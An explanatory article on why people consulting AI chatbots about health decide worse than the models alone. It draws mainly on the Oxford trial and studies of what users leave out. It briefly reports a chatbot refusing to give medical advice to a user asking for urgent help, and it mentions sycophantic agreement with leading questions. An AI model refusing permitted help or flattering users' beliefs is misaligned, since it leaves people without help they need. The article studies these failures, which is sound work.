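# Why people using an AI model for advice do worse than the model alone

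## What an advice task is and how a team is compared with a model

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, often give the right advice when they receive a full written account of a medical case. When members of the public discuss the same case with the same model, their final decisions are right less often. Researchers have studied this gap mostly in health, where several doctors can agree on the right answer beforehand.

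Suppose a man in his twenties develops a severe headache after a night out. It may be a hangover, a migraine or a subarachnoid haemorrhage, which is a bleed around the brain that needs immediate hospital treatment. With such a bleed, the pain typically reaches full strength within seconds or minutes, but he does not know this. He tells a chatbot that he has a terrible headache and feels sick, and asks what to do. After a few messages, he either goes to bed or calls an ambulance.

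In an advice task, a person with a problem consults an adviser, such as a doctor, a friend or a program, and then decides what to do. If the problem is medical, the person's health depends more on that decision than on the quality of the advice.

Researchers test chatbots with vignettes, short written cases that a participant acts out or a model answers, because they cannot wait for real emergencies. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) wrote ten for the Oxford trial reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. One concerns a young man with a severe headache after a night out (University of Oxford, *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*). The vignettes address the reader as "you" and give the symptoms, some details of daily life and the medical history, in that order. They contain more information than the decision requires, so the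 participant has to pick out what matters, as a patient would.

The participant's main answer is a disposition, the recommended level of care. Bean and colleagues offered five: self-care at home, a routine appointment with a general practitioner, urgent primary care, a hospital emergency department, and an ambulance. Three doctors revised each vignette until they agreed on one of the five, so a participant who guessed at random would be right a fifth of the time.

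A disposition can be wrong in two ways. Over-triage, recommending more urgent care than the case needs, wastes an evening and a doctor's time. Under-triage, recommending less urgent care than the case needs, can kill the patient. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health product, on 60 vignettes. Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026) reports that the product under-triaged 52% of the emergencies. It recognised textbook strokes and severe allergic reactions, but in less obvious emergencies, such as a dangerous complication of diabetes, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It also over-triaged nearly 65% of the cases that needed no doctor.

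That test used the model-alone condition, in which the model gets the full written case and answers it without a user. In the team condition, a person reads the case, talks to the model in their own words and then decides, and researchers score the person's final decision. An OpenAI spokesperson objected to the Mount Sinai result, saying that the researchers had judged the product on a single prompt, whereas people use it over several messages, answering its follow-up questions and adding detail. The objection is fair, but a test of the model alone cannot show whether a conversation would have made the result better or worse.

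### Three comparisons

A report that a chatbot "works" or "fails" as an adviser usually rests on one of three comparisons, which readers easily confuse. P is the share of decisions that people get right alone, M is the share that the model gets right alone, and T is the share that teams get right. In most trials, "alone" in the definition of P means without the model, and participants may still use a search engine or a health service's website, as they would at home.

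Comparing T with P shows whether the model helps people, and comparing T with M shows whether the team does worse than the model alone. Comparing T with the larger of P and M tests for complementarity, where the team does better than both the person alone and the model alone. The figures in this table are invented, and each is the number of right decisions per 100 cases.

| Invented task | Person alone (P) | Model alone (M) | Team (T) | T − P | T − M | T − better of the two |
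|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe headache | 40 | 80 | 55 | +15 | −25 | −25 |
| Child's rash | 70 | 55 | 65 | −5 | +10 | −5 |
| Back pain | 60 | 70 | 78 | +18 | +8 | +8 |

For the headache, a company could truthfully announce that its chatbot raised the number of right decisions from 40 to 55. A critic could reply, just as truthfully, that the same model gets 80 right when nobody stands between it and the case. The two statements fit together, because the model's lead over the person splits exactly into a part that reaches the person and a part that does not:

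M − P = (T − P) + (M − T)

With the headache figures, 40 = 15 + 25. The conversation delivered 15 of the 40 points that the model had to offer.

The rash example shows the opposite pattern. Parents using the chatbot do better than the chatbot alone but worse than parents without it. Only the back-pain figures show complementarity.

All of these patterns, or something close to them, occur among professionals. Bean and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Agarwal and colleagues in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI assistance than without it, and worse than the AI alone. They also cite Brodeur and colleagues (2024), who found that physicians with a language model diagnosed only marginally better than physicians without one, and worse than the model alone. Woelfle and colleagues (2024) did find complementarity when people and models appraised medical evidence together. The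 pairs reached accuracies of 89% to 96% on systematic reviews and beat both the people and the models. But Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, who pooled experiments from many fields in 2024, found that teams on average did worse than the better of the person and the model working alone.

In the Oxford trial, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, while members of the public using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, which was worse than people without a model. On disposition, the models alone were right in 56.3% of cases and people using them in under 44.2%, no better than people without a model. Members of the public therefore did not get even the partial benefit shown in the headache row.

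Which comparison matters depends on who is deciding. A health service considering whether to point patients to a chatbot needs to compare T with P, since its patients will otherwise search the web or trust their own judgement. A developer who wants to improve the product learns more from comparing T with M, because a large gap means the product probably needs something other than better medical knowledge. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the standard of complementarity, which they call synergy. It requires the team to accomplish something that neither partner could alone, or to do it significantly better. They would keep tests of the model alone, and object only that researchers often treat the model's performance alone as the sole question worth asking. Synergy makes sense as a goal for AI development, but it is a strict standard for the man with the headache. A chatbot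 that took him from 40 to 55 would be worth having even though it fell well short of 80.

M is also a slightly odd yardstick for advice, because the model alone can't replace the team when the man himself has to decide whether to pick up the phone. M is an estimate of what the conversation could have achieved if the model had received every fact and the man had taken in every piece of good advice. The estimate is too high, because the doctors who wrote the vignette had already picked out the facts a clinician would want and put them in order. A real patient starts without that list. But he also knows things about his own body and his own week that no vignette contains, so a real team has some room to beat the model that a team in an experiment lacks.

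### The path of an advice conversation

The gap between M and T must arise between the first message and the final decision. An advice conversation has five steps, though in practice people repeat the early ones.

1. The user describes the problem. The man types that his head hurts terribly and that he was out drinking. He leaves out that the pain came on within seconds, because nothing has suggested to him that this matters.
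2. The model asks for what is missing. Elicitation means getting from the user the facts that the advice depends on, and here a single question about how quickly the pain began might be enough. A model that answers straight away never learns it.
3. The model concludes. It can go wrong here with good information in front of it. Two participants in the Oxford trial sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage; the model advised one of them to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care.
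4. The user understands. A reply may mention dehydration, migraine and a bleed in the same paragraph. The man then has to work out that the least likely of them should govern what he does in the next ten minutes.
5. The user decides. He may accept all of it and still go to bed, because calling an ambulance for a headache feels absurd.

An error at any step can spoil the result. If each step went well in 90% of conversations, independently of the others, and a right decision needed all five, only 59% of conversations would end in one (0.9⁵). Real conversations don't fit these assumptions exactly. A good question at the second step can make up for a poor description at the first, and Bean and colleagues saw some users steer a conversation away from the model's mistakes. People can also reach the right decision after bad advice, because they knew better or guessed. The calculation still shows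 why it is hard to predict the outcome from a model's skill at the third step, which is most of what a test of the model alone measures.

The last two steps require two terms that are easy to confuse. Uptake is whether correct advice given in the conversation reaches the user's final decision. Reliance is how far a person follows the model's advice, whether it is right or wrong. Someone who does everything a chatbot recommends has perfect uptake, but will also follow dangerous advice, such as to lie down in a dark room when they have a brain bleed. Persuading users to trust the model more would therefore raise uptake, but it would also do harm whenever the model is wrong. Ideally, users would follow good advice and reject bad advice, but that is hard for people who consulted the chatbot because they could not judge the matter themselves.

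At the first step, some people withhold information on purpose. The Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 US adults in June 2026 and found that 26% of those who use chatbots for health would be not too comfortable, or not at all comfortable, sharing personal health information with one (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*). Companies have begun to get some of this information in other ways. The feature described in OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) lets US users connect their medical records and Apple Health data, which could spare them from having to remember a drug name or an old diagnosis. It would do little for the man with the headache, since no record describes how the pain began tonight.

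### How many people ask chatbots about their health

Kikuchi and colleagues found that 34% of US adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% use them to help decide whether to see a doctor, a decision close to the disposition question in the vignettes. Use falls with age, from 44% of adults under 30 to 17% of those aged 65 and over.

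KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, found that 29% of adults turn to AI chatbots at least monthly for health information and advice, up from 17% in 2024. The largest worldwide counts come from OpenAI, which has a product to promote. In *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026), it reported that more than 40 million people a day bring healthcare questions to ChatGPT, and that a quarter of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users do so in any week. Not all of these uses are advice tasks in the sense used here. OpenAI's total includes questions about insurance claims and bills, and many of Pew's respondents want a lab result or a doctor's diagnosis explained.

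In the Pew survey, 47% of people who use chatbots for health called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% called it somewhat helpful, and 5% were dissatisfied. These ratings are weak evidence that users make good decisions. A person who stays at home on bad advice and recovers anyway has no reason to complain, and nobody finds out what the model would have concluded from a complete account of their symptoms.

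A doctor often gets a chance to correct the result, but not always. KFF found in March 2026 that 58% of adults who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year later followed up with a doctor or another provider. Many of the rest presumably didn't need to. A quick check is also harder because most people, like the man with the headache, ask when their doctor's office is shut. OpenAI reports that seven in ten health conversations in the United States take place outside the hours of 8am to 5pm, which is about the share one would expect if people asked evenly throughout the day and night.

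## The Oxford trial and where the right answer was lost

To find out where the right answer is lost, researchers need the model's own answer, the whole conversation and the user's decision for the same case. Bean and colleagues collected all three in the Oxford trial. They recruited 1,298 UK adults between 21 August and 14 October 2024 through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and paid them £2.25 each.

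### How the trial worked

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups, each with roughly the demographics of the UK's adult population. Three groups consulted a chatbot: 340 people used GPT-4o, 343 used Llama 3 and 314 used Command R+. The other 301 people formed the control group. Each participant worked through up to two cases, and the researchers kept recruiting until every group had produced 600 answers.

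Members of the public were most likely to use GPT-4o, from OpenAI. Anyone can download and adapt Llama 3, from Meta, so companies might build medical products on it. Command R+, from Cohere, searches the internet before it replies. Participants did not know which of the three they were using. They had to send it at least one message and could send as many as they liked.

People in the control group were free to use their usual sources. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's, but a few used a chatbot. The trial therefore measures the effect of telling people to use a chatbot, which may differ slightly from the effect of using one.

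The ten cases ranged from a common cold to a bleed around the brain, and included gallstones, anaemia, pneumonia and a blood clot in the lungs. Bean and colleagues chose common conditions whose symptoms a layperson can describe. They wrote the cases from scratch, so the models could not have seen them in training.

Participants could see two questions throughout. One asked for the disposition, which had to match the three doctors' choice. The other asked them to name every medical condition they considered relevant. To score the second question, four more doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each case, and the researchers merged their lists. Naming any condition on the merged list earned the point. For the severe headache, the list included meningitis and cluster headache as well as subarachnoid haemorrhage, so a participant could earn the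 point without naming the haemorrhage. A program matched answers to the list, allowing for misspellings. The researchers checked 200 answers by hand and found that the program had wrongly accepted two and wrongly rejected two.

To test the models alone, the researchers asked each one the same two questions 60 times per case. They added this part after preregistering the trial, that is, publicly filing its design and analysis plan before collecting data. The plan therefore covered the comparison between chatbot users and the control group but not the comparison with the model alone. The researchers had to replace 98 people because the model never answered them, which if anything makes the chatbots look better than they were. Another 101 people dropped out partway, in similar numbers from each arm.

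### What people decided

Chatbot users named a relevant condition at most 34.5% of the time, while the control group did so more than 40% of the time, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*. Bean and colleagues report that the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high as the chatbot users' (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13).

VentureBeat's *Just add humans* reported that the control group was 76% more likely to identify the right conditions. That is too high, because the 76% is an increase in the odds (successes per failure), which are easily mistaken for probabilities. If chatbot users succeeded 34.5% of the time, they had 0.53 successes for every failure. Multiplying by 1.76 gives 0.93, or a success rate of about 48%. On those figures, the control group was about 40% more likely to succeed. That is still a large difference, and the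 control group also did better at naming the dangerous conditions that the doctors had marked as red flags.

The researchers found no clear difference in disposition between the four arms. About 43% of answers were right, and people in every arm tended to choose less urgent care than the case needed. Users of GPT-4o and Llama 3 chose slightly more urgent care on average than the control group, but the differences were small enough to be chance. This is somewhat reassuring for a health service worried about needless ambulance calls, but as Payne, Bean and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI in primary care*, it gives no reason to expect that a chatbot will stop people from waiting too long.

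The University of Oxford announced in a press release that chatbots were less helpful than search engines for medical advice. The trial supports that claim for naming a condition but not for choosing care, where the two did equally well. The control group had a better idea of what might be wrong but did not make better decisions, which is a reason not to treat a missed diagnosis in this trial as a missed emergency. People can write down "meningitis" and still plan to see a doctor next week, and they can rightly decide to go to hospital without being able to name their condition.

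Users may not have noticed that the chatbot had failed to help. People who had used GPT-4o made no better decisions than the control group, but in a survey after the trial they were more willing to recommend chatbots to friends and family for medical purposes.

### Dividing the loss in two

The model alone scored 94.9% on identifying relevant conditions, while users scored at most 34.5%. Bean and colleagues also measured an intermediate stage, the conversation itself. They used GPT-4o to extract every condition a model mentioned in each conversation, and checked whether any of them was on the doctors' list.

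| Share of cases | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | 94.9% |
| Model mentions one in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | 68.6% |
| Difference, in points | 29.0 | 32.2 | 17.6 | 26.3 |

The mean of 68.6% splits the gap in two:

94.9 − 34.5 = (94.9 − 68.6) + (68.6 − 34.5)

60.4 = 26.3 + 34.1

About 26 percentage points are lost before the model names a relevant condition, and at least 34 more are lost between that mention and the user's final answer. The second figure is a minimum because no group of chatbot users scored above 34.5%.

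Users named a relevant condition in at most about half of the conversations in which the model mentioned one (34.5 / 68.6 = 0.50). The true share is probably lower, since some users must have thought of the condition themselves. This is the trial's nearest measure of how often users adopted the model's suggestions, but it is imperfect because a mention can fall well short of advice. It counts as a mention even if the model lists the right condition fourth, after three harmless ones.

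The table also shows that Command R+ did worst alone but mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation. The margins of error are about six points either way, so the order could be due to chance. Its users did not benefit from the extra mentions, naming between 0.34 and 0.43 relevant conditions per answer, compared with 0.42 to 0.54 for users of GPT-4o.

Part of the second loss comes from how the models presented their suggestions. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct. Users then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Users had shortened the list, but they did hardly better than if they had picked from it at random.

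If users had kept 1.33 of the 2.21 names at random, they would have kept 60% of them, and a relevant condition would have survived in roughly 41% of answers (0.60 × 68.6). This is a rough estimate because it treats every conversation as average, but random selection would account for about 27 of the 34 points. Users may simply have been unable to tell which of the chatbot's suggestions to keep, so the second loss can be explained without assuming that they distrusted the chatbot or stubbornly overruled it. Payne, a GP and the trial's second author, gives an even simpler reason in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself*: participants did not always notice the diagnosis, or remember it when they came to answer.

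The gap was much smaller for disposition, at 12 points (56.3% for the models alone against at most 44.2% for their users). GPT-4o scored highest alone, at 64.7%, and its users scored at least 20 points lower, the largest drop of any model. Llama 3 scored only 48.8% alone, and its users did not do significantly worse. The researchers counted mentions of conditions but not of levels of care, so the 12-point gap can't be broken down by where the right answer was lost, as the 60-point gap for conditions can.

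The gap is small because the models, even when given every fact, chose the wrong level of care in 44% of cases, which left less accuracy to lose in conversation. Danielle Bitterman, who studies how patients use AI at Mass General Brigham, offers a likely explanation in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), a syndicated New York Times report. She says models learn mostly from textbooks and case reports, and get much less exposure to the free-form decisions that doctors learn by experience. Payne and colleagues describe the breakdown in the trial as a failure of communication more than of knowledge. That fits the results for naming conditions well, but for disposition, the models' own misjudgement reduced accuracy more than the conversations did.

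### What went wrong in the conversations

The counts show how often the right answer was lost before and after the model first mentioned it, and the transcripts give some idea of why. Bean and colleagues closely read 30 transcripts, one chosen at random for each pairing of a model with a case.

In 16 of the 30 transcripts, the user's first message gave only part of the information the model needed. Seven of these users added more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked and sometimes unprompted. The other nine never supplied enough. Nine in 30 is close to the 31% of all conversations in which no relevant condition came up, but with so few transcripts the match may be a coincidence. The share of incomplete first messages across all conversations could be anywhere from about 36% to 70%.

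The 30 transcripts don't quite support The Star's report that user error appeared to cause about half of the mistakes. About half of the users began with an incomplete message, but nearly half of those later completed it, and leaving something out is only an error if the person could have known to include it. One participant with the gallstones case told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that lasted an hour, but left out where the pain was and how often it came back. Both details point to gallstones, and the model suggested indigestion. Most people with stomach ache would leave out the same things. Andrew Bean, the trial's lead author, said in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (Riddle, 2026) that "people don't know what they are supposed to be telling the model."

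*How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (Amelung, Bean and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of the longest conversations in the Oxford trial. Two experts, who did not know which model they were reading, rated each conversation on a scale that medical schools have used to assess how applicants deal with patients. The scale includes structuring, which covers getting the essential information efficiently and explaining things in a way that suits the patient. No conversation with GPT-4o or Llama 3 earned a positive mark for structuring. The raters rarely saw a model ask a targeted question, and they found that users usually had to sort the information and judge the urgency themselves.

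Two of these conversations illustrate this. In the first, a participant described severe abdominal pain, and the model replied that the symptoms would probably pass. When told that they had gone on for months, with vomiting twice in the past week, the model called this a cause for concern. The participant then asked the disposition question directly, whether they needed to be seen that day. They asked it twice, and both times the model answered that it could find no information on the question.

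In the second, a participant playing an exhausted, breathless new mother began by asking for urgent medical help, and the model said it could not give medical advice. When she described her symptoms, it brought up angina and heart attacks. When she asked for all the possible causes, it listed dehydration, heat exhaustion, anaemia and low blood sugar. Anaemia fits a pale, breathless new mother better than the other three do, but the model didn't single it out. The reply counts as a mention of anaemia in the trial's scoring. Amelung and colleagues deliberately chose long conversations, and took them from only two of the ten cases, so their examples can't show how common such exchanges were.

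In the trial's best-known example, GPT-4o gave opposite advice in two conversations about a brain bleed. Both participants reported a bad headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The first called the headache terrible, while the second said they had "suddenly developed the worst headache ever" and repeated that it came on suddenly. The first reply, which The Star prints in full, suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended over-the-counter painkillers. The second reply raised the possibility of meningitis or a brain haemorrhage.

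The University of Oxford lists very different answers to slight variations in wording among the trial's main findings, and this pair of messages is the most striking example. The difference in wording was short but medically important, because only the second message said that the headache came on suddenly. That is the key fact in the case, and it would make a doctor more worried too. The first reply was still bad, because that participant had mentioned a stiff neck, which the biostatistician Lumley (2026) notes in *Medical chatbots* is itself a sign of something very serious. The model had enough information to treat the case as a possible emergency, or at least to ask how the pain began. Adam Mahdi, the trial's senior author, told Science News that nobody knows why the change in wording had such an effect. The wording may not be the only cause, because chatbots can answer the same message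 differently each time. Sending each message 50 times would be a better test than comparing a single reply to each.

Bean and colleagues found some errors that had little to do with missing facts. In two of the 30 conversations, the model first made a correct suggestion, then added wrong ones as the user gave more detail. In two others, it focused on a single irrelevant term, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. One model recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

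Users also had habits that made things harder. Several asked mainly closed questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could usefully say. Two seem to have judged the chatbot as they would a person, and one of them explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Others coped well. A participant with the kidney-stone case noticed that Llama 3 had misread the symptoms, corrected it and reached the right conclusion. Another deliberately held back some information and later used it to check the model's suggestions.

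### Objections to the comparison

The model alone had an easier task than the model in conversation, because doctors had already picked out the facts for it. Lumley considers whether this is unfair to the chatbot, and replies that learning what to ask non-specialists is an important part of training for doctors, lawyers and plumbers. Bean likewise says in The Star that users should not have to write the perfect question, and that chatbots should ask follow-up questions as doctors do.

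These replies settle who should close the gap, but 94.9% is still not a realistic target, because even a good interviewer would not get every fact out of every patient. The objection therefore weakens the case for treating all of the first loss, the 26 points, as avoidable. It doesn't apply to the second loss, because in those conversations the model had already named a relevant condition with the information it had.

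The first loss may also have a cause that neither side of this argument mentions. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) cites evidence that language models do worse when they get information over several messages than when they get it all at the start. Mahdi told Science News that people tend to give out information slowly and that partial information easily distracts chatbots. If so, some answers would go wrong even when the user eventually told the model everything, as in the two conversations that started well and then went off course. The trial can't separate this effect from missing facts, though a trial with extra arms could. *Towards Better Health Conversations* attributes the gap to users' difficulty in providing context. That difficulty can explain at most the first loss, the smaller of the two.

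Scoring also favoured the model alone. It could list as many conditions as it liked and needed only one to be right. People listed 1.33 on average, so they came close to having a single guess, as Bean and colleagues acknowledge. Some of the 60-point drop that most news reports led with, from 95% to 35%, must therefore reflect longer lists rather than better judgement. Disposition doesn't have this problem, because people and models alike had to pick one of five options, so the 12-point gap there is a fairer measure of how much was lost in the conversation. The comparison with the control group is fairer still, because those participants were also people answering the same questions under the same rules.

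Nobody in the trial was ill, and Ethan Goh, who leads a network at Stanford University that evaluates AI, objects in The Star that people may talk about made-up scenarios differently from their own health. It's hard to say which way this pushes the result. Someone earning £2.25 has little reason to read a long reply twice, and may forget to copy down a diagnosis that would worry a real patient. That would exaggerate the second loss. On the other hand, participants had the symptoms written out in a sensible order, while a frightened person at home has to work out what counts as a symptom. Bean and colleagues answer that written cases avoid putting anyone at risk, but concede that they leave out the urgency and stress of a real emergency. They recommend more realistic trials once chatbots succeed in this kind.

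The control group was acting too, which partly protects the comparison between the arms. But typing "headache stiff neck" into a search engine requires no acting, whereas a chatbot may ask whether the pain is worse when lying down, and a participant whose case doesn't mention this can only guess.

An OpenAI spokesperson told The Star that the company had since phased out the model used in the trial and that its current models are significantly better at health questions. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models will probably score higher on medical tests, but doubt that the gains will carry over to users. Their results partly support this doubt, since neither exam questions nor simulated users predicted how well real people would do. Payne writes in Gavi that studies of newer systems for triage suggest the same problems remain. But studies that give a newer model a written case, as the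 Mount Sinai test did, don't show whether people now get more out of the conversation.

A better model could help more with disposition than with naming conditions. The 2024 models were within about five points of a perfect score on conditions, so more medical knowledge could add very little, a point Mahdi makes in Science News. They were 44 points short of a perfect score on disposition, and a model that judged urgency well could improve users' decisions even if it conversed no better than GPT-4o. Newer models also ask more questions. According to figures OpenAI gave The Star, current ChatGPT models are roughly six times as likely to ask a follow-up question as the earlier version. But the 2024 conversations contained so few targeted questions that, even with six times as many, most users might still not be asked one. A question also helps only if it brings out a fact that the advice depends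 on.

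## What users leave out when they describe a problem

Like the man with the headache, many people leave out an important fact because they don't know that it matters. In the sessions behind *Towards Better Health Conversations*, people asked experimental Google chatbots their own health questions, and one woman said that "trying to figure out the level of information that I need to give" was sometimes one of her main difficulties. Patients rarely have this difficulty with a doctor, because the doctor asks for the information they need.

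A clear message can still lack the fact that determines the answer. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) calls this problem "patient-context ambiguity", which arises when the medical knowledge exists but the right answer depends on something about the patient that the message doesn't contain. For example, "Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?" is a clear question with no hint that a fact is missing, but the answer changes if the person asking has a stomach ulcer or is eight months pregnant.

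*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) estimates how often such a fact would matter, using the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,252 volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. These contained 15,555 conversations about health. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the safety of ChatGPT's replies from 1 to 7. Where the user had revealed something relevant in earlier chats, such as a chronic illness or a regular medicine, Gemini rated the replies again with that information. In each country, about a quarter of the conversations that had looked low-risk now scored 3 or below, the study's threshold for high risk. Only 6% to 10% of the high-risk conversations became low-risk. Conversations about fitness changed most, with the high-risk share rising by 26 to 30 percentage points. Heavy lifting, for example, is fine for most adults but not for someone with a recent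 surgical wound.

These users had already typed the relevant facts into ChatGPT, so reluctance to share them probably doesn't explain why they left them out. Some may have assumed that it remembered them. Others probably saw no connection between an old operation and a question about exercise. The one-in-four figure is only a model's estimate of risk, and the model may give a higher estimate after reading a list of someone's illnesses. The figure also comes from a subset of 5,657 conversations that were already riskier than average.

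Some users don't say that they are asking about themselves. General health information was the most common type of health conversation in all four countries, at 28% to 49%, and Roy Chowdhury and Garimella suspect that some of these questions were actually personal. *How people use Copilot for Health* (Costa-Gomes, Way and colleagues, 2026) classified nearly one in five of more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's chatbot as personal. The true share may be higher, because someone who asks what causes sudden headaches could be a student or could be having them.

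### Asking about a theory

Many people have settled on an explanation before they start typing. If the man with the headache has decided he is hung over, he may ask which painkiller works best for a hangover. His message contains his conclusion but none of the evidence for it, and a model can answer the question correctly without mentioning the bleed.

*What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people ask chatbots leading questions about their health. A leading question suggests its own answer, as when a patient asks whether a particular drug will work for their condition instead of asking what would work best. The paper's dataset, HealthChat-11K, contains about 11,000 English-language conversations in which people sought health information, with 25,000 user messages, filtered from two large public collections of chatbot conversations. About 23% of the messages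 seeking a treatment recommendation were leading, and about a third of the conversations with at least one message of this kind contained a leading one. Leading questions often followed an earlier question about treatment, so some users seem to narrow their questions as they go.

Two clinicians then judged 75 of the leading questions. One thought 26 of them asked about an inappropriate treatment, the other thought 28 did, and they agreed on 18. If those 18 are typical, about one treatment message in 18 pushes the model towards a treatment that both clinicians would reject (0.23 × 18/75 = 0.055). If we count all 36 questions that at least one clinician objected to, the rate doubles to one in nine. Some users asked what dose to take of a herb or supplement that isn't a standard treatment. One parent wanted to carry out a procedure on their child at home. The model correctly replied that only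 a professional should do the procedure, but it also explained how to do it.

Neither clinician objected to about half of the 75 questions, but even a sensible leading question can leave out information the model needs. This problem is separate from sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with whatever the user seems to believe, which is the usual worry about leading questions. "Will this help my migraine?" may come from someone whose neurologist diagnosed migraine years ago, or from someone who diagnosed himself an hour ago. The model can't distinguish these cases from the message, and in the second, the user has left out the symptoms that would correct his diagnosis.

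Yes-or-no questions cause similar trouble. If the man asks whether dehydration could cause his headache, the accurate answer is yes, but the same would be true of many headaches, so the answer tells him almost nothing about his own.

### Short conversations

People also bring habits from search engines, where a few words are enough and nobody expects a follow-up question. In HealthChat-11K, 55% of conversations were one message and one reply, and only 18% went beyond three exchanges. The average message was 24 tokens, about 18 English words. Users requested information almost four times as often as they sent any other kind of message, including descriptions of their situation. In conversations about mental health, however, users often began by explaining what was troubling them.

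Amelung and colleagues saw the same brevity in long conversations from the Oxford trial. Users typed single words without introduction or changed the subject without explanation. This would irritate a human listener, but it is reasonable with a machine that has no feelings to consider. However, users who write this way are unlikely to mention something important in passing, as people do when they chat to a nurse.

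The conversations in HealthChat-11K are a few years old, and the people in them knew less about chatbots than people do now. Exchanges were even shorter in a more recent hospital experiment. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave patients at a large public hospital in China access to a chatbot before their appointments. The chatbot invited them to describe their symptoms in detail, and two-thirds of their messages described symptoms and asked for a cause. Yet 81.5% of the conversations ended after a single reply. The patients were about to see a doctor, though, and may have been saving the details for the appointment.

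When a conversation ends after one reply, the model has only the user's first message to work from. A question at the end of that reply helps only if the user stays to answer it. Researchers can't tell from conversation logs whether people left because they were satisfied or had given up.

Chat logs can't show how often users leave out context, because they contain only what people typed. Paruchuri and colleagues could identify omissions only when the user later supplied the missing information. One person asked how to lower a level measured in a lab test, then mentioned that a clinician had called it genetic and said nothing could be done about it. The researchers present such cases as examples and don't report a rate. Any rate would be too low, because more than half of the conversations had no second message in which the user could have added a missing fact.

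Conversations are not always this short. Patients using chatbots built for particular rheumatic diseases averaged 4.1 exchanges per session, with a median of three, according to *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots*. People with a long-term illness have more to ask, but the chatbot's behaviour also affects how long the conversation runs. In the largest of the Google studies, participants with a question about symptoms sent an average of 3.3 messages to a standard model and 5.0 to a version that asked for details and showed its questions separately from its answers.

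During a long illness, a single conversation may also be too little to show what a patient has told a chatbot, because a fact missing from one message may have come up in an earlier conversation. Cao, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *More than Decision Support*, asked 25 patients to keep diaries of their chatbot use for four weeks. The patients returned to the chatbots at many stages of their care, to prepare for appointments, make sense of medical jargon or find comfort.

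### Writing for a machine

People may also write less because they doubt that a machine can use the details. In an experiment published in *Nature Health* in May 2026, Moritz Reis, Wilfried Kunde and colleagues asked 500 participants to write a report of symptoms for a common complaint, either an unusual headache or a flu-like illness. Some believed that an AI chatbot would read their report, and others that a doctor would. The researchers then assessed how suitable each report was for judging the urgency of the case.

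Symptom reports meant for a chatbot were less suitable than those meant for a doctor, even among participants who had the symptoms at the time. The University of Würzburg's *Medical Information Provided to AI Is Often Incomplete* (2026) calls the drop in quality measurable but doesn't quantify it. Reports for a chatbot were also about a tenth shorter, averaging 228.7 characters compared with 255.6 for a doctor.

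The average difference of 27 characters can't show what people left out. The missing text could be a detail like "came on within seconds" (22 characters), which in the headache case could decide whether the man calls an ambulance, or a greeting like "Good morning, doctor" (20 characters), whose absence would harm nobody. The average also doesn't show whether everyone wrote slightly less or a few people wrote almost nothing. The lower suitability scores are better evidence that some of the missing words were medically useful.

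The effect also looks too small to explain most of what users omit. Even the reports meant for a doctor were only about 45 words long, and the experiment didn't compare either set of reports with a full medical history. A typical message in HealthChat-11K is roughly 100 characters, less than half the length of the reports that Reis's participants wrote for a chatbot. The comparison is rough because the HealthChat figure includes follow-up messages and questions that need no medical history. Still, being asked to write a report seems to affect length far more than who is supposed to read it. This is encouraging because designers can change what a chatbot asks for more easily than what people believe about machines.

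The researchers' main explanation is uniqueness neglect, the belief that a machine matches people to standard patterns and can't account for their individual circumstances. Someone who believes this has little reason to mention those circumstances. The researchers also suggest that people may doubt an algorithm's ability to diagnose, or worry about privacy. The experiment varied only who people thought would read the report, so it can't distinguish these explanations from each other or from a habit of being brief with computers. The researchers recommend that chatbots show users an example of a good description and ask for missing details. Participants wrote a report rather than holding a conversation, so the experiment didn't test whether a follow-up question would have closed the gap.

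### Privacy

People who are uneasy about giving a chatbot personal health information have some reason to be. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (2026) points out that mainstream chatbots are not covered by the rules that protect what patients tell their doctors.

But embarrassment also leads people to use chatbots. Kikuchi and colleagues found that 18% of US adults, more than half of those who use chatbots for health, use them to get health information they are uncomfortable talking about. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) examined about 180,000 ChatGPT conversations, and in roughly a fifth of them users disclosed something about their health. Of those disclosures, 8% concerned stigmatised matters such as mental illness, sexually transmitted infections or drug use, and a similar share named a particular hospital or doctor. Users regularly volunteered their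 age, gender and occupation as context for health questions.

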